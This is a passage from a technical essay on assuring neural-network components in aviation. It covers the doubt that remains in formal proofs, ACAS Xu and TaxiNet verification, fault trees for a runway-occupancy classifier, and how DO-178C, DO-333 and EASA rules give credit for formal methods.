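and 72% of it comes from the doubt. Even if valid certificates implied no failures at all, the total would still be 0.0025. Reducing the doubt from 5% to 1% would bring it down to 0.0015. A certifier with its own correctness proof, like that of Tobler and colleagues, can remove some of the doubt, but not the part that concerns the choice of perturbation set.

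Littlewood and Rushby developed a way to calculate with this kind of doubt. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail critically however long it runs. At Sizewell B, for example, the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the hard-wired backup doesn't depend on software.

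For two ordinary channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, an engineer can't multiply the rates and claim one failure in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. Perfection is different because it belongs to the channel and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If someone knows how often A fails, learning that B is imperfect doesn't tell them whether A will fail this time. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

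P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

Assessors may still have doubts that affect both channels, such as whether anyone understood the requirements correctly. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for these doubts. In their example, A fails with probability 10⁻³ and B is imperfect with probability 10⁻², which multiply to 10⁻⁵. The shared doubts add another 10⁻⁵, for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The runway classifier can't serve as channel B because it has mislabelled 50 test images, and one known failure rules out a claim of perfection. Even a valid proof would not establish perfection, because the specification could be wrong. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the idea to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which has a tiny probability of failure instead of none, but a network with a 5% error rate is far from quasi-perfect.

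The reasoning works for a single certified cell, where a mistake requires the certificate to be false. If the engineer puts the chance of that at 1%, and sampling suggests that the network would err on at most one input in 10,000 even then, the product is 10⁻⁶. But the proof and the sampling both rely on the same label. If the person who labelled the picture overlooked an aircraft, both would support the wrong answer. If that happens with one picture in 1,000, the shared term is 10⁻³, a thousand times the other. Rechecking the labels would then reduce the risk far more than a better verifier could.

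### A proof and a test in one argument

Safety engineers have long tried to make up for the weaknesses of one argument by adding another. A British defence standard, Def Stan 00-55, suggested supporting a claim about software with both a logical proof and statistical tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare the idea to the saying that two heads are better than one.

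Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second argument helps. Their model's claim is that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. One argument for it is a proof, which can mislead if the specification is wrong. The other is a set of tests, which can mislead if the oracle, whatever decides if each test output was correct, is wrong. For the landing aid, the oracle is the people who label the images.

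In one of their examples, a successful proof alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, as do 4,602 tests without a failure alone. Together, the proof and the tests leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, so even here an engineer who treated the arguments as independent would be overconfident.

The 4.5% also depends on an assumption that looks too favourable. Littlewood and Wright describe errors in the specification and the oracle as positively associated, so that one makes the other more likely, but the numbers in their example imply a negative association. The specification is wrong with probability 0.35 and the oracle with probability 0.50. If these errors were independent, both would occur with probability 0.175, but the example uses 0.10. With a positive association of the same strength, their formula gives a doubt of 9.1%, so the second argument removes only about a quarter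 of the doubt.

Another of their examples does have a positive association, and the benefit is similarly modest. The proof alone leaves a doubt of 12%, the tests alone 7.4%, and both together 6.2%. This example is closer to the landing aid, whose labels are both part of the specification for the certificates and the oracle for the tests.

Adding a successful proof to test evidence can lower confidence in a claim. In one case, 10,006 successful tests alone raise an engineer's confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and a successful proof alone raises it to 96.6%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%.

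The assessor in this example thinks the system has less than a 1% chance of being perfect, so a proof of perfection is surprising. The model assumes that any system passes verification against a wrong specification, so a wrong specification would explain the proof well. The proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to almost 4%. A wrong specification also makes a wrong oracle much more likely, so the tests lose much of their value as evidence.

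Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the numbers in this example may be unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts would hold such beliefs. But the underlying reasoning is sensible. If a verifier certified 99% of the runway images at ε = 16/255, the engineer should first suspect a bug, because the best published networks reach about 40% on CIFAR-10 at half that ε.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

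An obvious objection is that nobody has measured the 0.95. Verifiers have a track record from competitions, but one bug can invalidate every certificate for a network, so a verifier's average error rate is a poor guide to its reliability on any particular network. There is no record from which to estimate the chance that 2/255 is the right limit for this camera.

Littlewood and Rushby write that there is no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, and that they chose 10⁻² because it seemed very cautious. They regard such numbers as expressions of an assessor's beliefs, not measurements. British assessors often limit claims for any system to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because some doubt always remains.

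An engineer who leaves the number out and treats a proof as certain has in effect set the doubt to zero, which is harder to defend than 5%. In workshop slides on "inevitable doubt", Strigini (2025) says current practice is to treat a "proved" probability as true. He contrasts this with using a conservative probability that improves as the system operates safely.

The engineer can also work backwards from the allowed failure rate to the largest acceptable doubt. If the landing aid is allowed to fail on at most 2 approaches in 1,000, the doubt in the example can be no more than about 2%. An assessor may find it easier to judge whether the doubt is below 2% than to estimate it.

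Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a more systematic method that calculates confidence from an argument's structure and accounts for how far its claims depend on each other. The method still needs judgements as inputs. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they treat probability as only one of four ways to assess an argument, alongside its logic, attempts to refute it, and the risks that remain.

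Tests can make the result depend less on guesses. They cannot replace other evidence for the strictest targets, since showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years. But they are good at exposing a badly flawed proof. Zhao and colleagues' framework uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the few beliefs an assessor can defend and assumes the least favourable values for everything else.

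In the example, the engineer could keep her 95% confidence in a failure rate of 0.001 and drop the guess of 0.05 for invalid certificates. Without tests, the worst case is that the aid always fails when the certificate is invalid, which makes the total probability of failure about 0.051. After 65 approaches without a failure, that case is ruled out and the total is at most 0.0013. The 95% still matters, because with 50% confidence this limit would be 0.0052. The 65 approaches also have to be a random sample of real landings, about 26 of them at dusk, and someone has to know what was on the runway each time.

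## From a correct component to a safe system

The engineer's sixth premise is that correct labels keep the aircraft off occupied runways. Even a perfect classifier doesn't guarantee this. If a van drives onto the runway two seconds before touchdown, the aircraft may hit it even if the label switches to "occupied" at once. A wrong label can also be harmless. If the classifier misreads one frame three kilometres from the runway and gets the next hundred right, the mistake probably won't affect the landing.

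Researchers have found both kinds of mismatch in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu tells an aircraft when to turn to avoid another one, called the intruder. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to imitate the table.

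Once a second, the system takes in seven numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two select one of the 45 networks, and the other five are its inputs. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to either side. The system issues the option with the lowest score.

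Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Each property covers a whole range of encounters, not just the neighbourhood of one recorded input. That was feasible because each network has five inputs, compared with the runway classifier's 10,000. Some of the results:

| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
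| 2 | Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

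Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may continue to turn even when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real discrepancy with the lookup table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

The number of broken properties therefore does not measure the number of dangers. Ladner and colleagues still use the same ten properties in the 2026 verification competition. The winner found 47 counterexamples, which correctly show that the networks violate the properties but do not identify 47 ways to crash. Leino and Fredrikson, whose method lets developers specify which labels must not be confused, used it to certify another safety property of ACAS Xu in a single run of a network, whereas earlier formal methods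 had needed hours.

### What the proofs left out

The ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single run of a network. Property 3 guarantees a turn when the intruder is directly ahead, but the turn could be in the wrong direction or too late, and the next second's advice could reverse it.

Suppose a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second while an intruder approaches from ahead. The network satisfies property 3 throughout. But an aircraft following its advice at 800 feet per second would move only about 210 feet to the side in ten seconds, compared with about 2,050 feet in a steady strong turn. Aviation engineers count anything closer than 500 feet at the same altitude as a near mid-air collision.

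*Reluplex* left open whether following the advice avoids collisions. Answering that takes closed-loop verification, which has four parts:

1. A model of the vehicle gives its next state (such as its position, speed and heading) for each command.
2. A model of the sensor gives the inputs that the network could receive in each state.
3. A verifier bounds the commands that the network could issue on those inputs.
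4. Starting from all permitted initial states, a program computes every state that the vehicle could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. It checks that none of these reachable states is unsafe.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards instead. They began with every state that counts as a near mid-air collision and calculated where the two aircraft could have been a second earlier. They rounded these earlier states to a grid, ran the networks on each grid point, and kept only the states where the system would have issued the advice that led to the collision. They repeated the procedure from those states. If no earlier states remain, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a state where encounters begin, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path to a collision.

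The chosen assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the sensors are perfect. The other aircraft also keeps a constant speed, turns at exactly the advised rate and responds immediately. The program checks for collisions only once a second.

The search usually found a collision path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding, near mid-air collisions still occurred. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

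A third case suggests that robustness certificates can miss inputs that are physically close but numerically far apart. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" as the direction to the intruder passed from one end of its numerical range to the other. Directions of 179.9° and −179.9° are 0.2° apart in the sky, but as inputs to the network they differ by 359.8°. A certificate for a small range around the first number would not cover the second.

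None of this contradicts the 2017 proofs, which left out how the aircraft moves, how one piece of advice affects the next, and how the system switches between networks. The 2022 result concerns an early set of networks and doesn't show whether the lookup table would have caused the same collisions. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof would apply to an installed system only if that system rounded its inputs in the same way.

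They also compared their backward search with random simulation. In 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at equal altitude, the simulation produced about 17 near mid-air collisions per batch. The aircraft using the system never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. The simulated collision rate doesn't estimate the failure rate in real flights, because the simulation sampled speeds and directions uniformly rather than according to how often they occur.

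A later paper, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), offers another way to connect open-loop proofs with safety. It builds on proofs about which actions keep a vehicle safe indefinitely, so a verifier only has to show that the network always chooses one of those actions. This is again a property of single runs, but it comes from the vehicle's motion instead of from intuition about good advice. The paper applies the method to vertical collision avoidance, where earlier researchers had both proved and disproved the correctness of a network in special cases.

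### When the sensor is a camera

ACAS Xu receives distances and angles as numbers, so Bak and Tran could assume they were exact. A camera needs a much more complicated sensor model.

TaxiNet is a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. From a picture taken by a camera on the wing, it estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle between its heading and the runway in degrees. The steering angle is then

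φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

At 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, a small steering angle of φ degrees turns the aircraft by about φ degrees per second. Suppose the aircraft starts 3 metres from the centreline, parallel to it, and adjusts its steering once a second. If TaxiNet's estimate of p may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres and its estimate of θ is exact, a simplified calculation gives these reachable states:

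| Time | Distance from centreline | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 m | 0° |
| 1 second | 3 m | −2.59° to −1.85° |
| 2 seconds | 2.77 to 2.84 m | −4.04° to −2.89° |

To prove the aircraft stays on the runway, a verifier continues such a calculation for every permitted starting state. The half metre in this example is an assumption about every picture the camera could take at a given position, in any light and with any skid marks on the ground.

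In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with an image generator. They trained it on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all showing a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The generator produces a picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene's appearance. Joining it to TaxiNet gives a network that a verifier can analyse, with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

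The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as its heading is reasonably straight. If it starts within 10° of straight ahead, it also settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. The generator made odd-looking pictures at the extremes of its two appearance inputs, so the researchers narrowed the inputs' range from ±1 to ±0.8. That was reasonable, but it reduced the set of pictures that the proof covers. To see what the generator missed, they measured how far each training picture was from the closest one it could produce. They can detect this way that the generator leaves out parts of the runway markings, but not that it leaves out rain if no training picture contains rain.

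The earlier study also shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16 to make verification possible, as Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) describe in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models taxiing with TaxiNet as a chain of random moves between a limited number of states. Such a model can give the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, but it needs good estimates of how often the network misreads a picture.

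A robustness certificate could help to extend results about generated pictures to real ones. If every real picture were within ε of a generated one, and the certificate showed that TaxiNet's estimates could change only slightly within that distance, the engineer could add that change to the allowed error. But someone would still have to show that every real picture is that close.

Newer image generators are more faithful. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a generator whose extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a known range of conditions. For taxiing, a 50,000-parameter version reproduced unseen simulator images better than the 2.76-million-parameter generator from 2021.

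Akinwande and colleagues tested whether a car could be proved to brake safely for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues, using an existing generator of grey pictures, had left 38% of the cells undecided. With the same generator, Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With their own generator of colour pictures, they have decided more than 80% of the cells so far.

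The network probably didn't cause most of the 3,464 failures. In the model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. By this calculation, no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states. Better perception would not help from those states, and the designers would have to limit the car's speed or detect obstacles earlier.

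Akinwande and colleagues also used simulated pictures, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera. Researchers can now verify much more about the modelled system than they could in 2021, but their evidence that the model matches the camera still comes from comparing sample pictures.

### A robustness bound in a control proof

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, show how a bound that holds for all pictures can be used in a proof about a vehicle. In their simulation, one car follows another, and a network estimates the distance between them from a camera picture. A distance estimate can change gradually, unlike a label, so it makes sense to ask how much a small disturbance to any picture could change the estimate.

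To find out, the researchers model two copies of the network side by side, give them pictures that differ by at most 2/255 per pixel, and bound the largest possible difference between their outputs. The bound is 0.0568 in the simulator's units of distance. If x is the original picture, x′ the disturbed one, F the network and d the true distance, then

|F(x′) − d| ≤ |F(x′) − F(x)| + |F(x) − d| ≤ 0.0568 + 0.0730 = 0.1298

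A separate analysis of the car's motion shows that the car stays within its safe range of distances and speeds as long as the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. Since the error bound of 0.1298 is smaller, the car is safe under the model's assumptions.

The certificate has a precise purpose here because the control proof determines how much error is tolerable. The weakness is that 0.0730 is the network's largest error on the researchers' own pictures, not a proven limit. If the network's error on a new picture exceeded 0.0832, the total could exceed 0.14 and the proof would no longer apply.

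Exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily cause an accident, though. When Wang and colleagues attacked the simulated camera with changes of 5/255, the error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car never left its safe range. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations became unsafe.

### A fallback that covers the missing proofs

The design of the system also affects how much a certificate has to prove. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the ACAS Xu networks with a small part of the original lookup table. They divided the possible encounters into boxes. The network handles a box if verifiers can prove that any advice it could give there is advice the table also gives there. Otherwise, the system stores the table's entries for that box. In flight, a checking program finds the current box and uses its stored entries if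 there are any, or the network if not.

In this design, a missing proof increases memory use only slightly. A false proof is still dangerous, because the system would use the network where it disagrees with the table. The full problem has about 37 billion boxes, so the researchers fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes.

The proofs show agreement with the table but do not show that aircraft avoid each other. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because aviation authorities have accepted the standard that contains it. They also record in their assurance case the objection that agreement with the table may not be enough, and they answer it with simulated encounters that compare the new system with the table.

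Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built an open-source version for two simplified collision-avoidance systems without a verifier. They ran the networks on every grid point of the lookup tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The networks were right on 99.65% of the points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the stored corrections, both systems agree with the tables at every grid point. Between grid points, however, the systems use the answer for the nearest grid point, whereas the proofs of Damour and colleagues cover whole boxes.

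Christensen and colleagues point out that this method can make even a poor network work, given enough memory. The landing aid can't use it because there is no table of correct labels for every possible picture of a runway, so its fallback needs another source of information.

### A fault tree for the landing aid

A fault tree starts with an accident and works down to the failures that could cause it. At an "and" gate, all the failures below must occur, and at an "or" gate, one is enough. Suppose the engineer adds a monitor that receives radio signals from aircraft and vehicles on the runway and warns the pilot directly. With invented probabilities for each approach, her tree might look like this:

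- **The aircraft lands on an occupied runway** (and)
  - The runway is occupied: 0.001
  - The classifier reports "clear" (or): 0.05
    - It misreads the picture without any disturbance: 0.048
    - A small disturbance flips a correct label: 0.002
  - The monitor gives no warning: 0.01
  - The pilot doesn't see the obstacle: 0.1

If the failures are independent, the probability of the accident is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the target is 10⁻⁷, the system meets it with the monitor but would miss it by a factor of 50 without one. Certificates make little difference in this version of the tree, because even ruling out every flip caused by a small disturbance would only lower the probability to 4.8 × 10⁻⁸.

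Certificates matter much more if someone attacks the camera on every approach. If the attacker stays within 2/255 per pixel, and 70% of pictures of occupied runways are correctly classified and certified, the classifier fails on at most 30% of approaches to an occupied runway. The probability of the accident is then at most 3 × 10⁻⁷. Without certificates, the engineer would have to assume every attack succeeds, which gives 10⁻⁶. To meet the target under attack, she would need certificates for 90% of these pictures with the monitor, or 99.9% without it.

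All these figures assume that the classifier and the pilot miss an occupied runway independently, which is doubtful because haze affects both the camera and the pilot. Suppose one approach in ten is hazy. In haze, the classifier misses an occupied runway with probability 0.32, and the pilot misses it with probability 0.82. In clear air, each misses it with probability 0.02. Their average miss probabilities are still 0.05 and 0.1, but the probability that both miss it is now about 0.027 instead of 0.005. The probability of the accident rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the system no longer meets its target.

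Redundancy has the same weakness. A second classifier trained on the same photographs would probably miss many of the same aircraft in haze. A pilot who trusts the aid may also look less carefully, so the pilot's errors would depend on the classifier's even in clear air.

### Guarding the network or verifying it

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that trust should rest mainly on defences of this kind. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want designers to trust the learned part as little as possible and to surround it with simpler components that engineers can assure by established methods.

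Researchers who verify networks reply that only proofs can cover what tests and safeguards miss. *Reluplex* notes that even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't rule out faulty advice for some input, because a network's inputs are continuous, and calls proofs "paramount" for certifying such a system. The hybrid ACAS Xu design also supports their case, because its fallback relies on proofs of where the network agrees with the table. Without those proofs, the designers would have to keep the whole table.

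For the landing aid, Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger case. The classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary pictures, which no robustness certificate can correct, while the monitor reduces the risk a hundredfold in the fault tree. But a simple guard must be able to detect the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards would need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, and they suggest using diverse sensors and narrower operating conditions to reduce the trust these guards require. The landing aid's monitor can detect an aircraft that transmits its position, but not a deer. If a deer is on the runway in haze, only the classifier and the pilot can prevent a collision, and the haze makes both less reliable.

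## How certification rules give credit for formal proofs

A developer can also use a proof to meet an objective in a certification rule, such as showing that a program's code complies with its requirements. If the certifying authority accepts the proof as evidence, the developer gets credit for it and may be able to skip some tests. Only an authority can give this credit, whereas a company can award its own maturity levels. The developer also has less freedom than when designing their own assurance argument, because the rule already lists what they have to show.

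The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It gives each program a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Software at more critical levels must meet more objectives. The supplement DO-333, issued with the standard in 2011, explains how formal methods can meet these objectives.

### What an applicant has to justify

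A team that follows DO-178C works down from system requirements through high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code to the executable program, and checks each layer against the one above. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the draft of DO-333 that they helped to prepare. A team that wants credit for a proof has to justify four things:

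- **Notation:** every symbol has a precise mathematical meaning.
- **Soundness:** the method never produces a false proof.
- **Assumptions:** the team has described and justified each one, such as the range of values that a sensor can produce.
- **Fidelity:** if the team translated a requirement from ordinary language into a formula, the formula is a conservative version of it, so that a program can't satisfy the formula and still break the requirement.

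Some neural-network certificates could meet these conditions. DO-333 recognises theorem proving, model checking (which explores every state a model can reach) and abstract interpretation (which computes safe over-estimates of what a program can do). NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* apply one method of each kind to a flight guidance system. Many certificates use interval bound propagation, a simple form of abstract interpretation, so their underlying method is already familiar in aviation.

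Randomized smoothing does not meet the soundness condition, because its certificates hold only with high probability. The developers of the landing aid could still submit smoothing results as statistical evidence, but not as formal analysis.

### Which tests a proof can replace

Brown and colleagues would let formal analysis replace many reviews of requirements, designs and source code. For the executable program, it can replace tests of some properties, such as the longest time the program can take or the most memory its stack can use. A team can also prove that the source code meets a requirement, but must then show that compiling the code preserves that property. Testing is still mandatory and is the main way to verify the executable.

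Airbus replaced some of its unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time, with what it calls unit proof. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the procedure:

1. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a formula that relates a function's inputs to its outputs.
2. An engineer writes the function in the programming language C.
3. A proof tool tries to show that the function satisfies the formula for every permitted input.

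Airbus used formal proofs instead of unit tests for parts of the software on the A400M, A380 and A350 aircraft. This took less effort overall, in particular because it made maintenance easier. Airbus still tested how the pieces worked together, including their timing and interaction with the hardware.

The developers of the runway classifier can't get credit for its proofs in quite this way. Suppose the requirement is that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters a correct label. The verifier found counterexamples for 90 images, so the network fails the requirement. The developers could weaken the requirement to "the label is correct and certified for at least 70% of test images", which the network meets. But the weaker requirement is a count over a sample, so the 700 proofs would support a kind of test result instead of replacing the tests.

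Teams that rely on tests have to measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have run, because untested code may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code is left over. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 replaces this measure with four activities, which Moy and Ledinot summarise. The team checks that every requirement has a complete proof with justified assumptions, that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, that outputs depend only on the inputs they should, and that no code lacks a requirement.

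For the landing aid, the developers can't show that their formal requirements specify an output for every input condition, because nobody has a formula for "occupied". Brown and colleagues would then have the team measure code coverage instead. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Neither way of showing that the verification is complete works for an image classifier, which is one reason authorities want new rules for machine learning.

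### Qualifying the verifier

DO-178C requires a team to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how. The team has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so for the intended use.

A network verifier would usually need qualification, since nobody can check its results by hand. A qualification test could have exposed the bug in averaging layers that led two verifiers to report the same false proofs. If the classifier has no such layers, the developers could instead exclude them from the tool's stated use.

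NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* examined soundness issues that could affect the qualification of formal tools and then simulated the qualification of two actual tool sets. For the landing aid, a proof checker might make qualification easier. If a small program checks every proof the verifier produces, the developers can argue that only the checker needs qualification. They could then update the verifier without repeating the whole qualification process.

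### A regulator tries formal methods on a learned model

EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could help certify neural networks in a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for the work that gives confidence in a trained model, from collecting data to checking the finished network. The project's April 2023 report applies formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. According to EASA, maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

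The project linked formal methods to objectives in EASA's concept paper on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. A stability requirement for the bearing might allow an estimate of 200 hours to move by at most 10 hours when the sensor readings change slightly. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes such a requirement as a single inequality. Let f(Z) be the network's output for a disturbed input Z, and let l and u be the lowest and highest acceptable outputs. The requirement is then that

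max(f(Z) − u, l − f(Z)) ≤ 0

for every Z within a chosen band around the original input, 5% in her example. With l = 190 and u = 210, an estimate of 206 gives max(−4, −16) = −4 and passes, while 213 gives max(3, −23) = 3 and fails. The verifier looks for the largest value that the left-hand side can take. It can do so for a band of 5% or of 1%, so the calculation doesn't help anyone choose between them.

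Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe verifying a network for the same task. Besides stability, they checked monotonicity, which concerns how the estimate responds to a steady trend in a condition indicator. For example, if the readings show a bearing wearing faster, its estimated life should not increase. This is a better requirement than most image classifiers have, because it comes from what engineers know about bearings, not from a researcher's choice of ε.

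Ideally, both properties would hold for every possible input. To make the task manageable, Kirov and colleagues checked them only around the points in a test set, and they left how much this approximation could miss to future work. The landing aid's developers face the same problem, because their 700 photographs do not cover the whole operating domain.

EASA also concluded that formal tools need further development before they can handle high-dimensional models (those with many inputs). A model that takes a 10,000-pixel runway picture as input is one of these. ForMuLA is therefore good evidence that a proof can address the wording of certification objectives, but weak evidence that the landing aid could earn credit this way.

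### European rules in progress

EASA passed ForMuLA's results to a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), run by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. MLEAP's final report of May 2024 covers whether data represent the operating domain, whether a model will perform well on new data, and whether it is robust. EASA lists three test cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions between drones, and inspecting aircraft for maintenance from images. The consortium sought practical means of compliance, the methods an authority accepts for meeting an objective. Formal proofs could be one such means, but Bezzecchi and colleagues say they are still being explored.

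EASA began to turn this research into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal it published on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act and sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework classifies AI systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the assurance requirements to the effect on safety. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect the framework to existing aviation rules. In September 2026, EASA was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

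A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a development standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Authorities could adopt it as they did DO-178C. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the committee had scheduled the first release for mid-2026 and limited it to levels C and D, because its members could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. EASA had also decided that it would not at first accept machine-learning components at levels A or B.

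This may exclude the landing aid, no matter how many proofs its developers supply, because a classifier whose mistake could contribute to a runway collision might well need level A or B. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggests a route to level A for simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, where formal methods could help show that no unintended behaviour exists. He excludes images and expects that complex networks will not yet meet the route's objectives.

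At level D, a developer may not need a proof. For example, Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the evidence consists of a description of the network and its intended use, details of the training data and process, and test results. Under these early rules, the least critical networks can therefore earn approval without proofs. The networks for which proofs would matter most are often too critical for the rules to cover or too large to verify.

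The FAA is also concerned more generally that the committee drafting the standard has put too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. Certificates might appeal to an authority with this concern, because they are evidence about the trained network.

### Two American reports on evidence

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), lists evidence the FAA and industry might need for machine-learning components. It defines evidence as a product of development, such as a data set or a verifier's report, together with a checkable statement about that product. The 700 proofs fit this definition well.

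They place formal verification alongside tests, simulation, data checks and monitoring during flight. It appears at several points in their scheme:

- Before training, it can show that a set of written requirements contains no contradictions.
- On the trained network, it can establish local robustness, including robustness to natural disturbances such as haze and blur.
- At system level, it can check a simplified model that combines the network with the aircraft.

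The report warns that local robustness offers limited guarantees because it covers the neighbourhoods of only a few points. It also describes formal verification as often infeasible for networks of realistic size, which makes statistical testing the most practical method in many cases. The report doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk, so a developer can't use it to work out whether 700 certificates would suffice.

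The FAA published a different approach in 2026. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, build their arguments on three Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit:

| Property | What the developer has to show | Where it arises for the landing aid |
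|---|---|---|
| Intent | The specified behaviour is what the stakeholders want | Whether 2/255 is the right limit |
| Correctness | The product does what its specification requires, in foreseeable conditions | The 700 proofs and the ordinary tests |
| Innocuity | Anything the product contains beyond its specified behaviour has no unacceptable effect | Whether the radio monitor catches the classifier's mistakes |

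A certificate mainly supports Correctness. The division is useful because an assessor who accepts all 700 proofs still has to ask separately about Intent.

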